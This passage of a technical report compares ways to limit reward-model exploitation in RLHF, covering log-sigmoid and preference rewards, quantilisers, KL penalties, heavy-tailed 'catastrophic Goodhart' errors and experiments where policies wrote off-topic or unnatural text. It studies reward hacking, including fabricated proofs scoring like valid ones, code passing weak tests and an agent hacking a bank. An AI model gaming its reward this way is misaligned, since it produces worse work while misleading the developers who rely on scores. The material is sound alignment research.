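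The logarithm also helps when several qualities matter. If people judge each quality independently, the sum of the LSC rewards is the log-probability that an answer is good in every respect. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another has 45% and 99%. Their raw scores, measured from the references, have the same sum, but the LSC rewards favour the first answer because its chance of being good on both qualities is 81%, compared with 45% for the second. A developer can also set a separate reference for each quality. Lowering the reference for one quality makes its reward level off sooner, so training concentrates on the other.

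Fu and colleagues propose Preference as Reward (PAR), which drops the logarithm:

PAR(x, y) = σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

PAR compares the policy's answer with reference answers sampled from the SFT model, where RL training starts, and by default averages the result over ten of them. PAR is the reward model's predicted probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to the SFT model's.

They give two design principles. First, the reward should be bounded, because very large rewards make it hard to train PPO's critic, a second network that predicts the reward still to come. Second, the reward should rise quickly at first and then level off, because they found low scores safer to optimise than high ones. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model, so its first answers score close to the reference, where the sigmoid is steepest.

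Fu and colleagues support the first principle with a theorem that the variance of the total reward the critic has to predict is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. In their experiments γ is 0.999, so the limit is one million, which is too loose to explain stable training. A simpler argument gives a much tighter limit. If we ignore the KL penalty, PAR gives each answer a single reward between 0 and 1, so the variance can't exceed 0.25.

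The slope of a reward curve shows how much reward an extra point of score adds. The table gives the slope at different distances from the reference answer's score.

| Score relative to the reference | Maximisation | Hard ceiling at the reference | LSC | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 below | 1 | 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 2 below | 1 | 1 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| Equal | 1 | Drops from 1 to 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
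| 2 above | 1 | 0 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 4 above | 1 | 0 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

LSC and PAR both continue to reward higher scores above the reference. Two points above it, the incentive to score higher is still 42% as strong as at the reference under PAR, and 24% as strong under LSC. Half of PAR's range lies above the reference. PAR's incentive is strongest at the reference answer's score, whereas RCfD's incentive disappears at the demonstration's score and then reverses.

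LSC and PAR also differ in how they reward improvements to poor answers. Under LSC, the reward rises fastest when the answer is poor, while under PAR it rises very little when an answer four points below the reference improves. Suppose one policy has a 50% chance of beating the reference on each of two prompts, and another has a 90% chance on one and a 10% chance on the other. PAR gives both policies the same total reward. LSC gives the first a higher total, so it suits a developer who cares most about avoiding bad answers.

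PPO implementations, including the one Fu and colleagues use, commonly standardise the learning signal within each batch, which can undo some of the levelling off. Suppose a batch contained only two answers, scoring four and five points above the reference. PAR gives them rewards of 0.982 and 0.993, but standardising turns these into −1 and +1, just as it would with the raw scores. In a real batch, the KL penalty and the spread of other scores usually keep such a gap small. A hard ceiling avoids the problem because both answers get the same reward.

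Google DeepMind staff co-wrote the papers on constrained RLHF and LSC, and staff at StepFun, a Chinese AI developer, co-wrote the one on PAR. But the experiments used small research models, so they aren't evidence of how any company trains the models it releases. The objective that OpenAI published for InstructGPT in 2022 has a KL penalty but no ceiling on the reward.

### Quantilisers

Another approach limits how much more likely training can make any particular answer. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, describes a quantiliser as an agent that ranks possible actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution. That distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it.

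Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. If D(a) is the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, a q-quantiliser takes it with probability

Q(a) = D(a) / q if a is in the top fraction q, and 0 otherwise

A quantiliser with q = 0.1 discards the lowest-scoring 90% of the trusted distribution and makes everything that remains ten times as likely, except that an action on the boundary gets whatever probability is left over. At q = 1 the quantiliser imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it picks the highest-scoring action that the distribution ever produces.

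The safety guarantee follows from the definition. Let h(a), which is never negative, be the harm that an action does and that the score fails to count. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so

Σ Q(a) h(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ D(a) h(a)

If answers from the trusted distribution do serious harm once in 10,000 answers, a 0.1-quantiliser does so at most once in 1,000. This holds even if every harmful answer gets a top score, so the limit doesn't depend on the reward model's accuracy. According to MIRI, Taylor also showed that quantilisation is optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way.

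A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection than a quantiliser, because it averages over all answers. A policy can raise the chance of a one-in-a-million answer to 10% with a KL divergence of only about one nat. A 0.1-quantiliser has a larger divergence from its trusted distribution, 2.3 nats, but it can raise that chance to at most one in 100,000. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, since it makes no answer more than n times as likely. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 samples, and with that many the guarantee is too weak to be of much use.

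For a language model, the SFT model could serve as the trusted distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay expanding on Taylor's paper, suggests sampling from a generative model under a suitable condition. For instance, a developer could keep sampling until an answer scores above the 90th percentile for its prompt, which would take ten attempts on average.

Training with a hard ceiling can approach the same result. Under the formula for the best policy, answers above the ceiling keep their relative odds, and the probability of answers below it falls to zero as β shrinks towards zero. The policy then becomes the reference model restricted to answers that reach the ceiling, which is a quantiliser whose q is the share of the reference model's answers that do so. A constant ceiling therefore makes q vary between prompts, while a ceiling at each prompt's 85th percentile fixes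 q at 0.15, so that no answer becomes more than 6.7 times as likely as under the reference model. PPO would only approximate this policy.

Bounding the reward isn't enough by itself. Because PAR lies between 0 and 1, the best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer at most exp(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. Fu and colleagues use a β of 0.005, which makes that factor e²⁰⁰, too large to limit the policy in practice.

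A quantiliser also restricts exploitation that happens below a score limit. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that get the same score. Neither a quantiliser nor a target can distinguish the two, but a quantiliser makes the fabricated argument at most 1/q times as common as it was in the trusted distribution. If the SFT model rarely fabricates arguments, the quantiliser won't do so often.

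Carey divides true performance into the score and an implicit part that the score leaves out, and shows that the guarantee depends on the implicit part. If the implicit part can only be negative, and averages at least −k in the demonstrations, the quantiliser's true performance is at least its expected score minus k/q. The guarantee no longer holds if the implicit part can also be positive without limit.

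Suppose half of the demonstrated answers have an unscored merit worth +100, and half have an unscored flaw worth −100. These average to zero, so the demonstrations look harmless. But if the flawed answers score higher, a 0.5-quantiliser picks only those. Reward models presumably underrate some answers and overrate others, so this problem matters in practice. Carey proves that when the implicit part has no limit in either direction, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

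MIRI also concedes in its announcement that quantilisers do poorly in repeated games. Part of the problem is that the factor of 1/q can multiply across actions. An agent that quantilises each of ten successive actions at q = 0.1 could make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely. A developer can avoid this within a single answer by ranking whole answers instead of tokens, but the problem returns in a long conversation or a task with many steps.

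A developer could use the bound to choose q without knowing where the reward model fails. If the SFT model's answers did serious harm once in 50,000 times and the developer could accept once in 1,000, q could be as low as 0.02. But estimating such a low rate directly would mean checking hundreds of thousands of answers, and the checkers would have to be able to recognise the harm.

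## The case for maximising reward under a penalty

The best argument for maximising reward, with only the KL penalty as a restraint, is that judging is easier than writing. A busy annotator who writes a mediocre summary can still tell which of two summaries is better, so a reward model trained on such comparisons can learn to recognise answers that are better than the annotator's own. A policy trained to maximise that reward can then write better answers than the demonstrations.

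InstructGPT's contractors ranked up to nine answers at a time. If the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed and the ranking is accurate, the best of nine is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and no person has to write it. Training that stops at the demonstration's score wastes this information whenever the demonstration is worse than the top-ranked answer. Only experiments can show whether trained models overtake human writers, but the argument depends only on the reward model staying reliable for some distance above the demonstrations.

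Comparisons also record what people reject. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, point out that demonstrations alone don't reveal people's preferences precisely. They think this matters most for safety, because a model has to learn exactly where acceptable behaviour ends. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, say that expert demonstrations can't cover the full range of what people want.

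On this view, a policy exploits the reward model because the model's scores are wrong or because the policy has drifted too far from the text that the model scores accurately. Developers should therefore improve the reward model or strengthen the penalty. A reward target leaves the errors in place and also discards the reward model's correct information about better answers.

### The exact solution

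The formula behind the analysis of hard ceilings also shows what "maximising" means here. In full, the best policy under a KL penalty is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

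The objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] over the policy's own answers. Putting the expression for r into it makes π_ref cancel, which leaves

β log Z(x) − β KL( π ‖ π* )

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the best policy.

With β = 0.5, each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability, relative to the other answers, by e², or about 7.4. An answer that the reference model never gives keeps a probability of zero. So the ideal policy reweights the reference model's answers rather than outputting only the highest-scoring text, and its average reward settles at a definite level.

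### A penalty is already a target

The policy π* maximises average reward minus β times KL divergence from the reference model. If π* has an average reward of m, any other policy with the same average must have a larger KL divergence. Therefore π* is the closest policy to the reference model among all those that average m.

A smaller β always gives a higher average reward, unless every answer has the same reward. Each average between the reference model's own and the highest possible reward therefore corresponds to exactly one β. By choosing β, a developer also chooses a target for the average reward, usually without knowing its value. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) use the same fact in a proof in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, where they call this kind of reweighting an exponential tilting of the reference distribution.

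On a single prompt, maximising reward under a penalty is therefore the same as aiming at a given average reward. Across many prompts, both differ from RCfD, which sets a separate target for each prompt, because a single β raises the reward by a different amount on each. If the reference model's rewards on a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the exact solution raises the mean reward by s²/β and has a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) nats from the reference model.

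If rewards on two prompts have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, and β = 0.5, the penalised policy gains 0.5 points on the first prompt with a KL divergence of 0.5 nats, and 8 points on the second with a divergence of 8 nats. If the demonstration on each prompt scores 2 points above the reference model's average, raising the average to match it requires a divergence of at least 8 nats on the first prompt and 0.5 on the second, so the two methods change the model most on opposite prompts.

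Under the penalty, the policy moves further on prompts where the scores are more spread out. This is sensible if the reward model is accurate, because a wide spread then means that some answers are much better than others and there is more to gain from changing the policy. On the first prompt, the demonstration's score is four standard deviations above the reference model's average, and forcing the policy to reach that score could push it towards very odd text. But erratic scoring also widens the spread, so the penalised policy moves furthest on prompts that the reward model scores erratically.

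### The same average with a thinner tail

RCfD also differs from a KL penalty in how it spreads rewards around their average. The following example was calculated for this report and is not an experimental result. Suppose the reference model's rewards on a prompt are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and β = 0.5.

Under ordinary maximisation, the exact solution multiplies the density of each reward r by exp(2r), which shifts the distribution up by 2 without changing its shape. A squared-distance reward aimed at 2.5, with the same KL penalty, multiplies the density by exp(−2(r − 2.5)²). The result is also a normal distribution with a mean of 2, but it is much narrower. Its mean is below 2.5 because the penalty pulls it down.

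| | Maximisation | Squared distance to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 2 | 2 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.2 |
| KL divergence | 2.0 nats | About 2.4 nats |
| Outputs scoring above 3 | 15.9% | 1.3% |
| Outputs scoring below 1 | 15.9% | 1.3% |

The squared-distance reward must produce a higher KL divergence, because exponential tilting reaches any given average reward with the least divergence possible. The difference is 0.4 nats, but the squared-distance reward also cuts the share of outputs above 3 by a factor of about 12. That is worthwhile if the reward model's serious errors begin at around 3. If answers above 3 really are better, the policy loses most of its best outputs, along with most of its worst. Both policies have the same average reward, so a developer who watched only that couldn't tell them apart.

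This example favours the penalty because very high rewards are extremely rare under a normal distribution. The penalty works much worse when they are more common.

### When rare errors are very large

Kwa and colleagues split the proxy reward into true quality and an error, and consider the case where the error is heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly, as x grows, than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Financial returns are a common example, whereas a normal distribution is light-tailed.

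With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can provably have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy can be built by taking all answers that score above some very high threshold t and raising their combined probability to c/t. These answers then contribute at least c to the average reward. As t grows, their new probability shrinks, and so does the KL divergence.

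Suppose ordinary answers have an average reward of zero, and the reference model has a 1/t³ chance of producing an answer that scores at least t. The table shows three ways to gain 10 points of average reward.

| Score of the extreme answers | Probability under the reference model | Probability after training | KL cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | One in a billion | 1% | 0.15 nats |
| 10,000 | One in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 nats |
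| 1,000,000 | One in a quintillion | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats |

With a light tail, such as a probability of e^(−t), the same gain would take about 10 nats in every row. When the tail is heavy, no penalty coefficient solves the problem, because Z(x) in the exact solution is infinite for every β. No best policy exists, and training can always reach a higher value.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if true quality is light-tailed, its average must return to the reference model's level as the KL divergence approaches zero. They call enormous reward with no improvement in quality "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The policy would look normal nearly all the time, because it would match the reference model except when it produced a rare extreme answer.

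A ceiling on each answer's reward removes the incentive. If no answer can earn more than 5, moving 1% of the probability to the extreme answers gains at most 0.05 instead of 10. The ceiling doesn't have to be near the demonstration's score, since even a ceiling of 50 would cut the gain to 0.5. So heavy tails are a strong argument for having some limit, but they don't help much in choosing where to set it.

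The limit has to apply to each answer's reward. Kwa and colleagues show that limiting only the average reward, for example with a sigmoid, fails. Once the average is high, raising it further adds almost nothing to the objective, so the policy gains more by reducing the KL divergence, which lowers quality again. The same reasoning reveals a weakness in constrained RLHF. If its rewards are heavy-tailed, the policy can reach the required average with the least KL divergence by producing a few answers with enormous scores.

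A fixed KL budget may not help either. Kwa and colleagues describe a toy model in which a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary answers, how often it exploits an error, and how extreme the error is. The policy can raise its reward within the budget by exploiting a more extreme error, but it must then do so less often or lower the quality of its ordinary answers. When the average reward is already huge, losing ordinary quality barely reduces it, so the policy gives up that quality.

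### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested probably don't. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The smaller model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, but it wouldn't be sensible to start RLHF from a policy that writes random text.

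Sampling rarely finds extreme cases, so they also used an algorithm that searches for token sequences with high scores. The best sequence scored only about 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary answers, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. Raising its probability to 1% would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and increase the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so it can't rule out worse ones.

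The penalty can fail even when errors have light tails, if the errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that quality rises without limit as β shrinks if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound. Independence is the doubtful assumption. In one of their counterexamples, the reward model makes errors only on answers of middling quality. The errors average zero and have light tails, but raising the score required of an answer eventually leaves only middling ones, because middling answers with large errors are more common than excellent answers. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

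A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier post on the same result, raised a practical objection. Training can normally reinforce an extreme answer only after the policy has produced it, and a score of 1,000 among ordinary scores would be easy to notice. The objection is plausible because a policy that writes a million answers during training has only about a 0.1% chance of producing a particular one-in-a-billion answer, unless training makes that answer more likely along the way. The reply was that future training methods might lead models to optimise well even in situations they had never encountered, and might be too opaque for developers to spot the outliers.

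The danger is probably greater for agents that earn reward from events in the world. The post describes an agent that maximises its wealth by hacking a bank, and simulated robots that exploit physics bugs to get values thousands of times higher than normal. But a ceiling on reward has a drawback in such settings. Kwa and colleagues note that a trading agent with a clipped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

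Developers can also replace the KL penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) analyses a penalty based on Rényi divergence, which penalises making a very rare answer common much more heavily than KL divergence does. At order 2, Rényi divergence is the logarithm of the sum of π(y | x)²/π_ref(y | x) over all answers. Raising an answer's probability from one in a billion to 1% gives a Rényi divergence of about 11.5 nats, compared with a KL divergence of 0.15. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence prevents unlimited growth in reward for a class of tails that includes some heavy ones, though not power laws such as the 1/t³ in the example. The case for maximisation can therefore still hold for that class, but with a different penalty from the one that most developers use.

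### Better reward models

If the problem is a faulty score, the most direct remedy is to correct the score. Researchers have tried several methods for this, and most still maximise reward.

#### Ensembles

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They combined the five scores cautiously, either by taking the lowest or by subtracting a multiple of their variance from their mean. Suppose four models score an answer 3 and the fifth scores it 8. The mean is 4, the lowest score is 3, and the mean minus half the variance is 2. An answer that only one model scores too highly therefore gains little.

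The researchers repeated Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with 25% of the labels deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement among annotators. With best-of-n sampling, both cautious scores prevented over-optimisation up to n = 12,500. With PPO, they reduced it, and adding a KL penalty of β = 0.01 prevented it completely. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times stronger (β = 0.2), which noticeably lowered the final quality.

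Ensembles don't help when all the models make the same mistake. If all five score a bad answer at 8, both cautious scores are also 8. Models trained on the same data are likely to share errors on unfamiliar text. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that over-optimisation still occurred in experiments with ensembles of four models.

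Dai and colleagues measured how much less accurate a reward model is on unfamiliar text. They trained the reward model to predict the next token in its own training data as well as to score answers, so that it could flag tokens outside that data. It agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of comparisons when the answers contained no flagged tokens, but on only 58.10%, not far above chance, when they did. Their method gives flagged tokens the lowest possible value during policy training and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged. The gold score kept rising with all three sizes of reward model they tried, even at KL divergences where policies trained with an ordinary KL penalty had started to get worse. Keeping the policy close to the reference model is therefore only a rough substitute for keeping it where the reward model is accurate.

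#### Information bottlenecks

Miao, Ding and colleagues try to stop the reward model from learning irrelevant features, such as length. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each answer into a small internal representation before scoring it. Training favours representations that predict people's choices and penalises any other information they keep about the text.

The representation also helps to detect exploitation. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were outliers, far from the SFT model's answers. The researchers penalise this distance during training, adjusting it for the normal spread of the SFT answers. They also track the share of answers that are statistical outliers, which developers can use to decide when to stop training early. Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty lets the policy change its wording freely as long as the representation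 stays in the usual region.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, penalise changes in how much the total size of activations shrinks between the input and output of the policy's final layer. With Llama3-8B on a helpfulness test, GPT-4 preferred this method to PPO with a KL penalty in 59% of cases and preferred the KL version in 11%, with the rest ties. Against InfoRM the margin was smaller, at 40% to 21%, and adding the new penalty to InfoRM beat InfoRM alone by 46% to 17%. Miao, Zhang and colleagues were testing their own method, but the results do suggest that developers can improve on the KL penalty without limiting the reward.

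#### Pessimistic reward models

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, find and correct the reward model's errors before PPO begins. For each prompt, their method (PET) samples 64 answers and selects the one the reward model scores highest. It then trains the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to an ordinary answer, while still predicting people's recorded choices between answers. This training preserves scores that those choices support and tends to lower scores without that support.

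PET was tested on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter models. The table shows how often a judge model preferred the policy's summary to a human-written one.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 nats |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 nats |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 nats |

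Without a penalty, the ordinary reward model produced a very poor policy, while the pessimistic one produced the best of the four. PET's lead over ordinary RLHF is only 0.6 percentage points, too small to show that it writes better summaries. More interestingly, the policy trained with the pessimistic reward model was still good after moving 114 nats from the reference model, so drift did no obvious harm once the reward model no longer overrated strange text. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the evaluation measured the true objective directly, and PET without a penalty scored 98.3 compared with 91.8 for ordinary RLHF. Both tasks are simple and the models are small, so it remains unclear whether PET could make the penalty unnecessary for a large general-purpose assistant.

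#### Learning from demonstrations and comparisons together

Li and colleagues use demonstrations to improve the reward model, whereas RCfD uses them to limit the reward. Their method alternates between two steps. First, PPO improves the policy against the current reward model. Then the reward model learns to score demonstrations above the policy's latest answers, while still fitting people's comparisons.

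In a simplified setting, standard RLHF in effect adds a reward implied by the demonstrations to one learned from the comparisons, regardless of how much data supports each. Joint training on both weights each source by its amount of data, so a small, noisy set of comparisons does less harm. In experiments with policies of 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, joint training scored higher than standard RLHF on an independent reward model. In the 1-billion-parameter runs, it also stayed closer to the starting policy. With 7-billion-parameter models, it beat the other methods across six standard benchmarks, and its reward model was more accurate, especially on reasoning.

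If the method used demonstrations alone, their reward would still act as a target. The policy would maximise reward throughout, but the reward model would keep adjusting until it could no longer separate the demonstrations from the policy's answers. For a typical reward model, whose last layer is linear, the two would then have the same average score. Comparisons can move the final policy away from that point, which lets it improve on the demonstrations where people's choices support this.

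### Rewards that developers can check

Some tasks don't need a learned score. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests, then give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Only a correct answer earns the maximum reward, so the usual reason for stopping short of the maximum doesn't apply.

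In this case, the exact solution multiplies the reference model's odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β) and preserves the relative probabilities of different correct answers. If the reference model is right 10% of the time and β = 0.2, the ideal policy is right 94% of the time. As β approaches zero, the policy approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers. In this example, that limit is about 2.3 nats from the reference model, and further optimisation can't move the policy past it because no answer can receive a reward above 1.

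When an automatic check scores correct answers 1 and wrong ones 0, RCfD and maximisation are the same method if the demonstration is correct. RCfD's negative squared difference in reward is then 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, which is the ordinary reward minus one. If the demonstration is wrong, RCfD rewards wrong answers, which no developer would want. A target below the maximum only makes sense when high scores are unreliable. Scores from an automatic check can still be unreliable, since code can pass weak tests without solving the problem.

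Even a perfect check of the answer doesn't determine how the policy should reach it. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies strategy collapse, in which RLVR leaves a model with too few ways of solving a problem. In its model of training, each strategy earns a fixed reward, and the KL-penalised policy again has the exponential form. If two strategies are equally common at first and earn rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, the better one ends up 7.4 times as common at β = 0.05.

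This result holds only if training treats each strategy as a unit. If 0.9 and 0.8 are success rates and training could reward each correct answer separately, the exact solution would make the better strategy only about 1.1 times as common as the other. The paper's analysis is therefore a warning about training in practice, where a slightly more accurate strategy may drive out a useful alternative.

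## Does limiting the reward stop exploitation?

An experiment can show that a limit stops exploitation only if the same training leads to exploitation without it. The movie-review experiment by Rita and colleagues meets this condition, since maximising the reward produced text that a judge model almost never identified as human writing. Their summarisation experiment does not, because even the unpenalised model wrote natural summaries.

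### A target for movie reviews

The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, received the first ten tokens of a positive IMDB film review and continued it for up to 160 tokens. The rest of the human-written review was the demonstration. The reward was the raw "positive" score from DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama chat model judged whether each new review was positive, which the researchers call success, and whether a person had written it, which they call naturalness. When judging naturalness, the model also saw a real review written by a person. The table shows the share of "yes" answers.

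| Method | Average reward | Success | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviews | 2.01 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Model before training | 1.10 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| SFT on the human reviews | 1.58 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Maximisation, no penalty | 2.96 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Maximisation, β = 0.1 | 2.52 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Maximisation, β = 0.3 | 2.01 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| RCfD | 1.97 | 0.93 | 0.68 |

Without a penalty, the policy's reviews were as positive as people's, but the judge labelled only 9% of them as human-written. The classifier scored their sentiment correctly but didn't measure whether the text read like a review, so the policy's reward didn't fall when its text stopped reading like one.

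RCfD avoided the collapse. Like unpenalised maximisation, it had no KL penalty, and it used the same learning rate and batch size, so its reward target probably prevented the collapse. Success rose from 0.73 to 0.93, and naturalness stayed the same as before training.

The policy trained with a penalty of β = 0.1 also avoided the collapse and did slightly better than RCfD on both measures. Its reward was half a point above the human average, so the damage doesn't begin as soon as a policy outscores the demonstrations. With β = 0.3, the policy's reward matched the human average exactly, and it did slightly worse than RCfD.

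Small gaps, such as the one between 0.68 and 0.74, are weak evidence. The judge recognised only 73% of the real reviews as human, and Rita and colleagues say that its scores depend heavily on the wording of the questions and are mainly useful for detecting extreme cases. A fall to 0.09 is such a case.

The comparison may also be unfair to plain maximisation. For each method, the researchers searched over training settings and reported the model with the highest average reward. When nothing restrains the policy, this rule tends to select the model that has exploited the classifier most. Stopping training earlier might have produced text that was both positive and natural.

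### Ceilings and saturating rewards

Fu and colleagues tested many more kinds of limit. They trained Google's Gemma2-2B with PPO on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answer comparisons. Their reward model picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs, so the policy had many errors to exploit. At ten points during training, they used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the policy's answers against the SFT model's on 256 test prompts. They presented each pair in both orders, because judge models can favour whichever answer comes first.

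With the plain reward, the score kept rising while the win rate fell. One user asked for an introductory slide on microchips in aerospace, and the policy's answer began "In enchanting architectural mosaics, fuse captivating cosmic threads". In a run on another dataset, a user wanted to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. The policy praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length without comparing prices.

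Capping the reward at 5 and raising the KL penalty from β = 0.01 to β = 0.1 both reduced the damage. The higher penalty lowered the reward and improved the win rate. Fu and colleagues describe the two effects as similar, so this test is evidence for limiting the reward, but not for choosing a ceiling over a stronger penalty.

They then compared several ways of changing the reward or the reward model. The table gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of test instructions, after one pass through the training data. The win rate, adjusted for answer length, is against the SFT model, so 50% means no improvement.

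| Reward used in training | Length-controlled win rate | Answer length relative to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% | 2.2 times |
| Standardised with a running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 3.5 times |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of a running mean | 0% | 3.4 times |
| Log-sigmoid-centered (LSC) | 47.6% | 1.7 times |
| WARM, a reward model made by averaging the weights of five | 60.7% | 1.2 times |
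| Min-max scaling | 67.0% | 1.3 times |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1.3 times |

Some of these policies had stopped giving usable answers, while others clearly beat the SFT model. WARM puts no limit on the reward and still avoided the collapse, which supports the argument for improving the reward model. But two other methods for improving the reward model had win rates of 0%. One of them, ODIN, is designed to separate quality from length, yet its policy wrote the longest answers, about four times as long as the SFT model's.

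When the researchers trained with the three best methods for a second pass through the data, PAR's win rate stayed high, while those of WARM and min-max scaling fell.

However, the standard setting in these runs was β = 0.005, a twentieth of the penalty that had already helped. The table therefore compares PAR with maximisation under a very weak penalty. It doesn't show that PAR beats maximisation under a well-tuned penalty.

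PAR also makes a weak KL penalty more effective, as a short calculation shows. With the unshaped reward and β = 0.005, a policy gains from raising its score as long as each extra point adds less than 200 nats of KL divergence. Under PAR, the limit is 50 nats at the reference answer's score and only about 1.3 nats five points above it. The policy still has some incentive to score higher, but the penalty soon outweighs the gain.

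### Why some limits failed

The clipped reward probably failed because its limit rises with the policy's average score, although Fu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

This can't be the whole explanation, because min-max scaling also uses running statistics and worked well. It subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the range between the lowest and the highest. Dividing the reward by a number has the same effect as multiplying the KL penalty by that number. If scores have ranged from −10 to 10, min-max scaling turns a β of 0.005 into an effective β of 0.1, the stronger setting that had already reduced exploitation. If the policy then finds scores above 10, the range widens and the effective penalty grows.

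The same reasoning fits the failure of standardisation, which divides the reward by its standard deviation. If that were 2, the effective β would be only 0.01. These ranges are illustrative, but they suggest that min-max scaling may have worked mostly by strengthening the penalty.

LSC has a fixed limit for each prompt, but it levels off later than PAR because its reference score is higher, at the SFT model's 85th percentile. If the SFT scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of one point, then at three points above their average, LSC still gives more than two and a half times as much extra reward as PAR for the same further gain in score. That may explain why LSC's policy ended up slightly worse than the SFT model on AlpacaEval. It did slightly better than the SFT model on MT-Bench, another set of test questions.

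Fu and colleagues also tried a steeper version of PAR's curve, centred three points above the reference. This reward also stays between 0 and 1, but exploitation still occurred later in training. So bounding the reward isn't enough if the curve levels off too far above the reference.

Even PAR may level off too late. The reward model's predicted chance of beating the SFT model tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 80%, but tracked them poorly beyond that. An 80% chance corresponds to a score about 1.4 points above the reference, where PAR's incentive to raise the score further is still 64% of its maximum.

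Measuring scores relative to a reference answer also mattered. Applying the same curve to the raw score did substantially worse than PAR, even when PAR used only one reference answer per prompt. PAR's results were about the same with one reference as with ten. These findings fit the fact that raw scores contain an arbitrary constant for each prompt.

### Less exploitation, or a steadier critic?

PAR might help because it weakens the incentive to exploit the reward model. It might also help because smaller rewards keep PPO's critic accurate, a possibility that Fu and colleagues emphasise.

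PPO uses the gap between the actual rewards and the critic's predictions to determine which tokens to make more likely. If very large rewards make those predictions inaccurate, the errors make the policy's updates too large and push the policy in poor directions. In the researchers' runs, the critic's error was smaller and steadier with PAR than with the unshaped reward.

The two explanations predict different changes in the reward score. Exploitation raises the score while quality falls, whereas a breakdown in training should lower both, because the policy also becomes bad at earning reward.

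To test how widely PAR's benefits held, Fu and colleagues trained four models on about 43,000 examples of helpful dialogue from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. They used PPO, advantage actor-critic (A2C) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). A2C is simpler than PPO but also has a critic. GRPO has no critic and instead compares each answer with others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. The table shows the results for the unshaped reward, as judged by GPT-5-nano.

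| Model | PPO | A2C | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
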